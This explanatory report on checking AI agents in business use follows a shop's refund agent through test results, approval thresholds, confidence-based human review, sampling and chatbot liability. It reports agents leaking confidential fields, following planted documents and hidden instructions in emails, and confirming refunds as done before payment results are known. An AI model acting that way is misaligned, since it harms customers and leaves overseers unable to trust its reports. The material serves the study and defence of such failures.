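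Only 13 runs fell into the category of actions that a stated policy forbade, such as deleting records the company had to keep. Most of the harm was in what the agents wrote, so a limit on payments would have prevented few of the violations. Sadon and colleagues recommend a check outside the model that searches every outgoing reply for confidential fields.

The 40% is not an error rate for everyday work, because every task except the harmless twins contained a trap, and the gateway blocked all changes, whereas in a real company most would succeed. Most tasks also used instructions that didn't mention safety, and nobody approved the agents' actions. After seeing a first version of the results, Sadon and colleagues decided how to grade some unclear cases, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. People read only the flagged runs, so the true number of violations could be higher.

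The overall rates are a poor guide to how a model would handle refunds. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and order support, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. Claude Opus 5.5 had 3 violations in 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents, while GPT-6 Astra had 12. The shop should test models on its own kind of work before choosing one.

Sadon and colleagues conclude that companies should treat "done" as a claim and check it against the system's own records. If the agent requests a refund and writes "Your refund is on its way" in the same step, it writes the message before the payment's outcome is known. The shop's software should hold the message until it has read the payment status, and send it only if the status supports it.

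The shop also has to decide which record to rely on. In one task, Zendesk listed a ticket as solved, but planted Slack messages said that someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models relied on the Slack messages, in 47 of 57 runs. In another task, a refund needed the finance department's approval to be recorded in Jira, a tracking system, and the user said that Finance had approved it on a call. The correct response was to leave the refund unconfirmed. A program that checks Jira for the approval would block the refund even if the agent accepted the user's claim.

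### Simulation before release

A company can test its own agent in a simulation before giving it access to real systems. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes making this a formal requirement for deployment. The company would first write down what the agent may do, which regulations apply and how independently it may act. Software would then generate test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules. For each rule, it would generate at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where the agent should detect a violation, plus cases on either side of any numerical limit. For the shop's 30-day rule, the tests would include damage reported on day 30 and on day 31.

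An agent that passed at least 95% of scenarios could be deployed. One that passed between 80% and 95% would need a senior person's approval, and the gate would block any agent below 80%. A signed certificate would record the result and become invalid if the agent's code, the model or the description of the rules changed.

Tuan and Sanyal tested how well such scenarios cover the rules. They generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare settings in the United States and Vietnam and compared them with 125 legal requirements. Their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common approach that combines invented types of user with types of situation. Simply asking a language model for scenarios covered 41%, and giving it excerpts from the same rules covered 45%. The method's lead over these two could be due to chance. Tuan and Sanyal have not shown that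 certified agents are safer.

They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold, and ran the tests. Depending on the method, the tests caught 40% to 57% of the faults. The proposed method caught the fewest, at 40%, but caught 51% and 56% when other models generated the scenarios.

The gate and the simulation software are still designs. The 95% and 80% thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the study reached 95%. The proposal also requires the scenarios to cover 95% of the applicable regulations, about twice what the method achieved. A single AI judge did the scoring, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The shop can still test both sides of every limit without the gate or the software, but it will need enough cases for the pass rate to be informative.

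### How companies limit agents in use

Companies have mostly dealt with unreliable agents by giving them less to do. Based on 60 survey responses, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. The teams they interviewed set these limits because tasks were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable, and long runs took too much time. Research prototypes ran for considerably more steps. Newer agents can work for much longer, so the limits may have loosened since 2025.

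Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of their agent's steps in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each step but can't change the order.

Some teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates software faults and writes reports, and engineers make the repairs. The agent can't damage the system, but its reports can still mislead engineers or reveal confidential data. Three teams let their agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated environment, where rule-based checks inspected the changes before they reached the real system. Sandboxes work better for code than for refunds, because a test copy of the order database can show which record a refund would change but not whether the customer's bank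 will accept the payment. Once an agent can reach the real payment system, isolating its files and network connections no longer helps much. In Uchibeke's example, a sandbox permits a $500 charge by an agent whose limit is $100, because the connection is allowed.

Other teams put a restricted interface between the agent and the company's systems, or gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it. The shop could give its agent a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an item, and calculates the amount itself. The agent then can't enter $84 for a $48 kettle, so nobody has to check for that mistake. Copying an employee's permissions is easier to set up but gives the agent more access than one refund requires.

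### Approving each step or setting limits in advance

Asking a person to approve every step quickly becomes impractical. Waghmare and Sufi analysed 1,209 recorded agent runs on ordinary test tasks, which contained 8,761 tool calls, or about seven per run. Requiring approval only before actions that were hard to reverse or might leak data would have led to 1,904 requests, or 1.6 per run. Requiring it before every change would have led to 1,895, so the more careful sorting didn't save reviewers any work.

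The careful method did catch more attacks. In 29 runs where an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, it would have required approval every time, while the simple method would have required it 18 times. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. The recordings came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and can't show whether a person would have refused approval.

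AWS argues against relying on human approval as the main control because it reduces the agent's autonomy and leads to approval fatigue, which the tests of Claude Code users confirmed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that human approval is hard to scale as companies prepare to deploy agents by the thousands. Limits set in advance also cap the possible loss, which human approval can't guarantee because reviewers miss errors. If the shop allows at most $2,000 a day in refunds without approval, the agent can't lose more than that through its refund tool, even if every decision is wrong.

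The case for requiring approval is strongest when an action cannot be undone. In *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, Sarginson (2026) argues that agents need human authorisation that a company can verify. *Parallax* (2026) proposes automatic rollback for actions inside a company's own systems, but still requires a person to approve irreversible actions outside them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires someone to authorise such actions explicitly, but allows them to do so in the written policy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that these systems rarely had any way to undo outside effects such as payments.

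A person can also notice a problem that no rule covers. If forty customers report cracked lids on the same day, each refund may be within the limits, but an employee would suspect a bad batch or fraud.

Deciding which actions need approval is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, 75 stayed the same and nearly all the others moved to a less reversible class. Labels supplied with the tools differed from the draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A company should therefore work out what it could recover after each action, given its own systems and permissions.

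A rough calculation can set the refund agent's approval threshold. Suppose each review takes two minutes of an employee's time, which costs $1, 5% of refunds are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones. Reviewing a $48 refund then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.40 × $48 = $0.96, slightly less than the review costs. Reviewing a $480 refund saves an average of $9.60. The break-even point is $50, assuming the shop loses the full amount of each wrong refund and reviewers never block a good one. Below $50, fixed limits and a daily cap make more sense.

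Some refunds stay uncertain no matter who approves them, because there is no evidence of when the item broke. For expensive items, the shop has to get better evidence, accept the loss, or stop letting the agent handle that kind of refund.

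## How much of the work must a person still review?

The $50 approval threshold sorts refunds by amount alone. A $48 refund that the agent was unsure about goes out without review, while a $60 refund with a clear photograph and a recent delivery date waits for an employee. The shop could instead send employees the decisions that are most likely to be wrong. How much review this saves depends on how well the shop can identify those decisions and how often its employees get them right.

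### The reliability formula

Suppose the agent reports its confidence in each decision. The shop accepts decisions at or above a confidence threshold without human review and sends the rest to an employee. The share it accepts is the coverage, c, and the rest is the review burden, 1 − c. Let a be the share of accepted decisions that are right, and h the share of reviewed decisions that are right after review.

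With a coverage of 60%, the shop accepts 600 of every 1,000 refunds, and 600 × a of those are right. Employees review the other 400, of which 400 × h end up right. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives the reliability of the whole process. For any coverage:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The residual error rate is 1 − R.

Suppose the shop wants 94% of refunds to be right, and its employees get 95% of reviewed cases right. It can choose between two agents that each decide 90% of refunds correctly. Agent A is right on 98% of the 60% of decisions in which it is most confident, and on 78% of the rest. If the shop accepts the most confident 60% and reviews the others, R = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 96.8%. That exceeds the target, so the shop could lower the confidence threshold. If it accepted another 16% of all refunds, drawn from the less confident group, it would review only 24% and still get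 94.1% right.

Agent B's confidence doesn't indicate which of its decisions are right, so 90% of accepted decisions are right wherever the shop sets the threshold. R is then 0.9c + 0.95(1 − c), or 0.95 − 0.05c, which reaches 94% only if c is 20% or less. The shop therefore has to review at least 80% of agent B's work, even though both agents would score the same on an accuracy test.

Weak human review limits how reliable the shop can be with either agent. R is a weighted average of a and h, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. With agent B, the shop can't get above 95% even if employees review every refund. With agent A, full review would lower reliability from 96.8% to 95% if employees redo each case from scratch and overrule the agent on refunds where it is more accurate than they are.

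The value of h usually varies, although the formula makes it easy to treat it as fixed. If employees inspect the agent's decisions instead of redoing them, h depends on how many wrong decisions reach them and how many of those they catch. Agent A's confidence score concentrates errors in the review queue, as intended, so 22% of the decisions there are wrong, compared with only 10% in agent B's queue. To bring both queues up to 95% accuracy, employees would have to catch 77% of agent A's errors but only half of agent B's.

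In the experiments on checking code and grading, people caught about 40% of errors. If the shop's employees caught the same share and never changed a correct decision to a wrong one, reviewing 40% of agent A's work would give a reliability of 93.5%. To reach 94%, they would have to review every refund from either agent, so agent A's better confidence score would save no work. At a target of 93%, however, they would need to review only about 34% of agent A's decisions, compared with 75% of agent B's.

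### What makes a confidence score useful

A confidence score can be a very inaccurate estimate of the probability that a decision is right and still be useful for choosing which decisions a person reviews. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in every right decision and 90% in every wrong one. It is far too confident when it is wrong, but a threshold of 93% separates all the right decisions from the wrong ones.

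Researchers therefore measure both calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

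A model's confidence scores can rank its answers well but misstate how often it is right, or the reverse. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a leading model on 100 research-level conjectures in mathematics. Its average stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. The scores still separated the conjectures it resolved from the others with an AUROC of 0.71, so they would have helped someone decide which attempts to review first.

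A well-calibrated confidence score can still mislead if it ranks answers poorly. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help a person choose which answers to review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports something close to this in a small model that mostly answered questions about short passages. The model's stated confidence was among the best calibrated of the scores compared, but it took only 8 different values across 10,705 answers and was barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a gate using this score would have accepted almost every wrong answer.

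Alves and Vermeersch got much better results by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using answers they had already graded. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers. A company that rents a model usually can't see this internal activity, but classifiers that use only the question, the passage and the answer still reached an AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the first classifier. The first classifier worked less well on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, so the shop would have to train one on its own refunds.

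Large models are also often confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six developers stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers. A company that accepted every answer above 80 without review would miss those 120 errors.

An agent's confidence score depends on when the shop asks for it. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of their attempts succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still too high but closer to the success rate. A score the refund agent gives before looking up the order is probably a poor basis for deciding whether an employee should see the case.

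Confidence scores are less useful on difficult work. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) compared scores across 20 combinations of model and task, and found that they were worse at ranking good answers above bad ones where the models were less accurate. Those are the tasks where companies most need that ranking.

Asking the model to check its own answer sometimes produces a better score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), this self-check raised the share of science questions a small model could answer from 1% to 46%, with an error rate of at most 10%. But on questions built around common misconceptions, it did worse than a simple measure of the probability the model had assigned to its own words.

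Some companies let the agent itself decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models did this inconsistently and differed a lot in when they asked. Training a model to reason about its uncertainty and how serious a mistake would be brought it close to the best possible decisions. Without such training, a threshold set outside the model is easier to test, because the company can try many thresholds on the same saved decisions.

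### Choosing which cases to review first

The $50 break-even point was based on every refund having the same 5% chance of being wrong. With a confidence score, the shop can make the same calculation for each refund. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and a review costs $1, reviewing is worthwhile when the chance of an error times the amount is more than $2.50. A $48 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong comes to $0.96, so it isn't worth reviewing. With a 20% chance, it comes to $9.60 and should go to an employee, as should a $480 refund with a 2% chance.

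This calculation needs real probabilities, so calibration matters here. The shop can fix poor calibration by counting how often past refund decisions with each score were wrong, but this won't fix poor ranking, because relabelling the scores leaves the decisions in the same order.

When a company can review only a fixed number of answers, the value of each review also depends on what the reviewer can do about an error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of choosing which 144 of 720 answers to review. The answers were about financial tables and scientific claims, and half were wrong. One queue put the riskiest answers first. The other also took into account how serious each error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it from the evidence. Nearly all the answers selected in both queues were wrong, but the evidence was sufficient to fix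 about 43 of the errors in the first queue and about 102 in the second.

But the second queue left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including every answer that claimed more than its source supported, because these were hard to correct. The researchers planted all the errors, set the values for severity and ease of repair themselves, and didn't test any human reviewers. They also gave no credit for stopping an answer that a reviewer couldn't fix. For refunds that would be a mistake, since an employee who can't work out the right amount can still hold the payment.

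### Sixteen systems on the same medical audits

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, is the best test of how these quantities combine. It tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and state its confidence.

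The researchers randomly divided the cases in half. On the first 375, they looked for the confidence threshold that needed the least human review while exceeding the target reliability by at least five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other 375. A review policy qualified only if the lower end of its estimated reliability, at 95% confidence, met the target. Across all targets, 95% of the policies they tried qualified, but only 46% would have without the five-point margin. A company that picks a threshold and reports its performance on the same cases will therefore usually overstate its reliability.

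These are some of the results for a target of 76%. Accuracy is from the first half of the cases, and everything else is from the second.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Human success rate needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
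| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None is enough |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4). Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were essentially unrelated, so a company can't use a model's accuracy on this task to estimate how much review it will need.

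GLM-5.2 had the lowest review burden and was the only system that failed to qualify. Its threshold gave an estimated reliability of at least 81% on the first half of the data but only 76.2% on the second. That is just above the target, but the estimate rests mostly on the 334 verdicts that the threshold accepted, a sample small enough that the true reliability could be as low as 72.5%. Better reviewers would not have changed the result, because they would have seen only 41 cases, and getting every one right would have raised that lower bound by about one point. The problem was the choice of threshold, since the model was as accurate as any in the study. With a larger margin, it would have qualified with people reviewing 32% of cases.

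The gap between two systems in how much review they need depends partly on luck, because a threshold can only fall between confidence values that the system uses. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five values, and no threshold on the first half reached the target without sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, but it needed nearly twice as much review at this target because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. Claude Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more robust. At a target of 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 needed a person to review 41.6% of cases, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.4.

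The weakest part of the study is its treatment of human review, because no clinician reviewed the cases the systems flagged. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, regardless of which cases they were. This caps reliability at 90%, and at a target of 85% every system needed people to review more than 90% of its work. When the researchers lowered the assumed rate to 80%, the average share of work needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%. When they raised it to 100%, the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 at the 76% target almost disappeared, with 25.6% and 27.2% of their work needing review.

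A rough calculation from the published figures implies that both systems were right on about 55% of the cases they sent for review. Reviewers who inspected those verdicts would have to catch nearly 80% of the errors to reach the assumed 90% success rate. If they caught 40%, as people did with code and grading, about 73% of reviewed cases would end up right. That would be enough for Claude Sonnet 5 to qualify, which needs 67.7%, but not for GPT-5.4, which needs 80.5%. Clinicians who redid each audit from scratch might do much better, but it would take them longer.

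A 76% target is also low. It allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, which few hospitals would accept for decisions about treatment. Newer models would probably reach 76% with less review, but the study doesn't show how much review they would need to reach 95% or 99%.

A company may not need a confidence score for every verdict. Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule that sent every "can't tell" verdict to a person and used confidence only for the others. It required slightly less review on average, 49% instead of 53%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. "Can't tell" verdicts were right only about half the time, compared with about three-quarters for the rest. The rule that sends every gift-card refund to an employee also selects a whole category for review, regardless of confidence.

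### From a successful demonstration to daily use

Pilots often test only accuracy, and only on a few examples. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, measured how many AI setups pass such a test but fail a stricter one. It used six tasks from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms, screening names against a list and checking whether an account balances. Four models did each task in three ways, which gave 72 combinations, each run three times.

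To pass the demonstration standard, a setup had to get one case completely right on one run. The production standard had four parts:

- at least 99% of the individual pieces of information had to be right across all cases and runs;
- the same input had to produce the same output each time;
- at least 95% of quoted passages had to appear in the source;
- the AUROC of the stated confidence had to be at least 0.70.

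Fifty-seven of the 72 combinations passed the demonstration standard, and 32 passed the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 had accuracy problems. The other three failed the production standard only because they gave different outputs for the same input, which a single demonstration can't reveal. One model was right on 93% of items across all tasks but only 32% when checking account balances. It did about as well as chance at judging whether an account balanced, and it rarely found the right discrepancy. A manager who saw it correctly flag one faulty account would have had no reason to suspect this.

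Ahuja then estimated the share of output that a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. Ahuja chose a threshold using half the cases and tested it on the rest, as in the medical audits.

| Setup | Share a person must inspect | Error limit held | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: does the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
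| Also checks its own answer | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain setup gives no confidence, so a reviewer can't choose what to skip and must check everything. Asking for citations and confidence halves the review burden and adds about two seconds. In the abstract, Ahuja describes the self-checking setup as the only one that failed to hold the error limit, but the paper's results show that the setup with citations and confidence also broke it, in 3 of 20 combinations compared with 4 of 20 for self-checking. A difference of one combination is no evidence that self-checking is riskier. However, self-checking doubles the time with no sign of making the answers more accurate, so the case for it is weak.

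The review burdens assume that reviewers correct every wrong item they inspect. The plain setup got 3.8% of items wrong. If reviewers caught 40% of those errors, 2.3% of items would still be wrong after they reviewed every item, more than twice the limit.

This is a small study by one author, and Ahuja describes it as a first measurement. The production standard reflects Ahuja's own view of what a regulated firm needs. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are tidier than real ones, so real work would probably need more review. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for giving the right answer. Ahuja found the mistake only because the result looked implausible. The 49% and 44% therefore suggest that stating confidence can save a lot of review, but they are not reliable enough for a bank to use in planning.

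### Checking the work that nobody reviewed

Once the shop accepts 60% of refunds without review, it stops seeing the errors among them. The agent may have been right on 98% of those refunds in testing, but the shop needs a way to notice if that changes, such as having an employee check a random sample of accepted refunds.

The sample size depends on how low an error rate the shop wants to show. If 1% of accepted refunds are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So if the shop checks 299 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number for factory inspection. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes a sample of 2,995. *Sample size required for no failures*, from the guide to the Python library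 reliability, calculates this number for a batch of lights. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked without finding an error gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the error rate.

At two minutes a refund, 299 checks take about 10 hours and 2,995 take about 100. If the shop finds one error, it would need to check 473 refunds in total, with no others wrong, to support the same claim of an error rate below 1%.

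These numbers assume that the employee notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly says that when a drug trial finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the employee catches 40% of wrong refunds, 299 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%. To show that it is below 1%, the shop would need 748 clean checks. The shop would probably do better to have someone decide each sampled refund without seeing the agent's decision.

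The shop often doesn't need such a strict result. Suppose it checks 200 of agent A's accepted refunds and finds four errors. Agent A's accuracy on accepted refunds is then probably between 95% and 99.5%. Even at 95%, the reliability formula gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 95%, which is above the 94% target. This assumes h is 95%, so the shop should also check a sample of reviewed refunds.

Random sampling is impractical for very rare errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 1 in a million would take ten million cases. It proposes sampling more heavily from the kinds of input where a model tends to fail, and correcting for how common those inputs are. For example, the shop could check a larger share of gift-card refunds and weight the results by the proportion of its refunds that involve gift cards. This saves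 work only if the shop knows which kinds of refund the model tends to get wrong. It should still check some refunds of every kind, in case errors appear where it doesn't expect them.

### What to test again after a change

A review burden applies to one version of the agent, one threshold and one mix of cases. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that need only a new calculation from those that require running the agent again. Applied to the shop, their approach looks like this:

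| What changed | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|
| The target or the cost of review | Recalculate the threshold and review burden from saved results |
| The reviewers, their screen or the time they have | Measure h again, then recalculate |
| The way the shop grades a decision | Grade the saved results again, if they contain everything the new grading needs |
| The model, the prompt or the tools | Run the agent again, choose a new threshold and test it on cases kept aside |
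| The kinds of refund that customers request | Collect cases that reflect the new mix, then do the same |

A better model still needs to be tested again, because it can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates to small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On one set of basic programming problems, each of five updates broke 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 solutions that the old version had got right. They tried to predict which answers would break, using the new model's confidence and several measures of how much its behaviour had changed, but no measure worked best across all tasks and updates. The shop therefore can't limit its testing to the refunds where the new model seems unsure.

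A confidence threshold set for the old model may also accept a different share of the new model's decisions. One of the 16 systems in the medical audits used 5 different confidence values and another used 36, so a 90% threshold could accept most of one model's decisions and few of another's.

AI judges need the same review as agents. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested the effect of switching to a newer model for judging search results while keeping the same prompt. Major updates could make the judgments much worse. Minor updates were usually safer, but less so when the prompt took the judge through a fixed series of steps, perhaps because a small change at one step can alter the final verdict.

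A company may not know that its model has changed, because providers sometimes update a model without changing the address at which customers reach it, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. The paper recommends a set of tests for each kind of risk and a review whenever results fall below agreed limits. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises companies to stay on a fixed model version where the provider allows it, and to rerun their tests after every update, however minor. Sending the agent a few standard requests each day can also reveal an unannounced change before customers notice.

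A change in the mix of cases can lower reliability even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 99% of agent A's accepted decisions on ordinary refunds are right, but only 89% of those on gift cards. When gift cards make up a tenth of accepted decisions, 98% are right overall. If they rise to 40% after Christmas, the figure drops to 95%. Because the shop has tested both kinds, it can work this out without running the agent again. If the shop starts selling furniture, it has no results for furniture refunds and needs new test cases.

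If an updated agent fails its test, the shop shouldn't keep adjusting the threshold until the same cases pass, because it would be fitting the threshold to chance features of that sample. Chatrath and colleagues require fresh cases after any such adjustment. A shop that updates its agent every month therefore needs a steady supply of refunds for which the correct decisions are known. Some can come from the random checks on accepted refunds and from reviewed refunds that an employee decided from scratch.

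## How does checking differ between internal and customer-facing use?

A shop can easily collect refund cases with known correct decisions by letting employees use the agent before customers do. When an employee corrects one of the agent's drafts, the shop gets a record of the mistake and the right answer. If the agent answers customers directly, most of its mistakes leave no such record.

### The same mistake in a draft and in a chat

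Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days, but the agent writes that the limit is 60. In the internal version, the sentence appears in a draft that an employee reads before anyone outside the shop does. In the customer-facing version, the agent posts it in a chat on the shop's website.

The employee applies the 30-day limit every day and has a good chance of spotting the error. The customer asked because they didn't know the limit, and even one who suspects that 60 days is wrong has little reason to say so, because the mistake is in their favour. Customers are better at noticing mistakes about their own order, such as a reply about a toaster when they bought a kettle.

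An employee who reads every draft still misses errors. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and employees catch 40% of the errors, as people did in the experiments on code and grading, 30 wrong replies go out, compared with 50 if the agent replied directly. Counting the 20 corrected drafts would also suggest an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 5%. Before the shop uses these records to judge whether the agent is ready for customers, someone should decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the drafts.

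A draft can wait for hours, so the shop has time for slow checks. A customer in a chat expects a reply within seconds, and a caller expects one almost immediately. The AI judge that checked every step of a simulated refund took about 10 seconds, which is fine for a draft, slow for a chat and too slow for a phone call. A policy rule that takes 0.05 seconds works for all three. The shop can ease the time limit by having the agent confirm right away that the request has arrived, while the refund waits for an employee.

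Customers also have more opportunity than employees to manipulate the agent. A shop knows who its employees are and can dismiss one who cheats, but a customer can open a new chat and try again. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a single conversation could be expensive. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, cites a Reddit post about a chat assistant that made up an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order for more than £8,000. The post is anonymous, so the details may be wrong.

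Keeping the agent internal doesn't remove the risk of customers hiding instructions in their emails, because an agent that drafts replies for employees still reads those emails. It may follow a hidden instruction whether its reply goes to an employee or directly to the customer. An employee who reviews the draft only gives the company another chance to notice the problem.

If an employee catches a wrong draft, the shop loses a few minutes of their time. A wrong reply in the chat usually hurts the customer first. Someone who reads that they have 60 days to return a kettle may wait 45 and then find that the shop won't take it back.

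### Who deployed agents serve

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of 67 deployed agent systems (about 35) mainly served the company's own employees, 40% (about 27) served external customers and 8% served other software. The gap between employees and customers is small enough to be due to chance.

The interviews are better evidence that companies prefer to start internally. Teams said they released agents to employees first because mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone is available to catch them. Even the agents built for external users usually assisted experts, who checked the output. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates how many agents deal with the general public unsupervised.

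An internal agent can also affect people outside the company. Clinicians use the agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, but its mistakes can delay a patient's treatment.

Only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Two of those ran voice agents and struggled mainly to respond quickly enough. The other 15 could let the agent work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. In the survey, 66% of respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said that an agent that takes minutes can still be ten times faster than a person doing the same job. Work that can wait leaves time for human review, though companies may not have chosen it for that reason.

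The insurance agent is one of two documented cases that combine an AI judge with human review. The other handles incidents in live computer systems. In both, the judge gives every response a confidence score. Experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. This is the arrangement in the reliability formula, plus a check on responses that would otherwise go out without human review. Companies usually keep these systems' error rates private, so it is hard to tell how well they work.

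An agent that works well for employees may still fail with customers. Employees who know the agent's habits will reword questions it tends to misunderstand, or leave out details that confuse it, but customers won't. Kelly and colleagues' results on reworded questions suggest that a month of success with employees' wording is weak evidence that the agent will handle customers' wording.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

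The best-known case on chatbot errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over a refund. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

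Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that Air Canada was negligent, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the company was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

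Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees that brought the total to C$812.02. That is a small sum for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 500 passengers had relied on the same wrong answer and each lost the same amount, the damages would have been about C$325,000.

The case also shows how slowly a company can learn of an error. Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November and emailed Air Canada a screenshot of its answer almost three months later, on 5 February. Three days after that, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A customer without a screenshot would have found it much harder to prove what the chatbot had said.

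Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. The tribunal also never decided whether a clear contract term would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its terms but didn't submit them. The legal standard was reasonable care, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show how it had tested its chatbot and checked its replies might have a better defence.

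Testing may not be enough in Germany. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) links the Air Canada case to a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which reached a similar result under a different law, the one on misleading commercial practices. A consumer association had sued a cosmetic medical practice because its chatbot described the two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had that qualification. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the practice's own conduct, even though the software had produced them without human involvement, because the practice had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it behaved.

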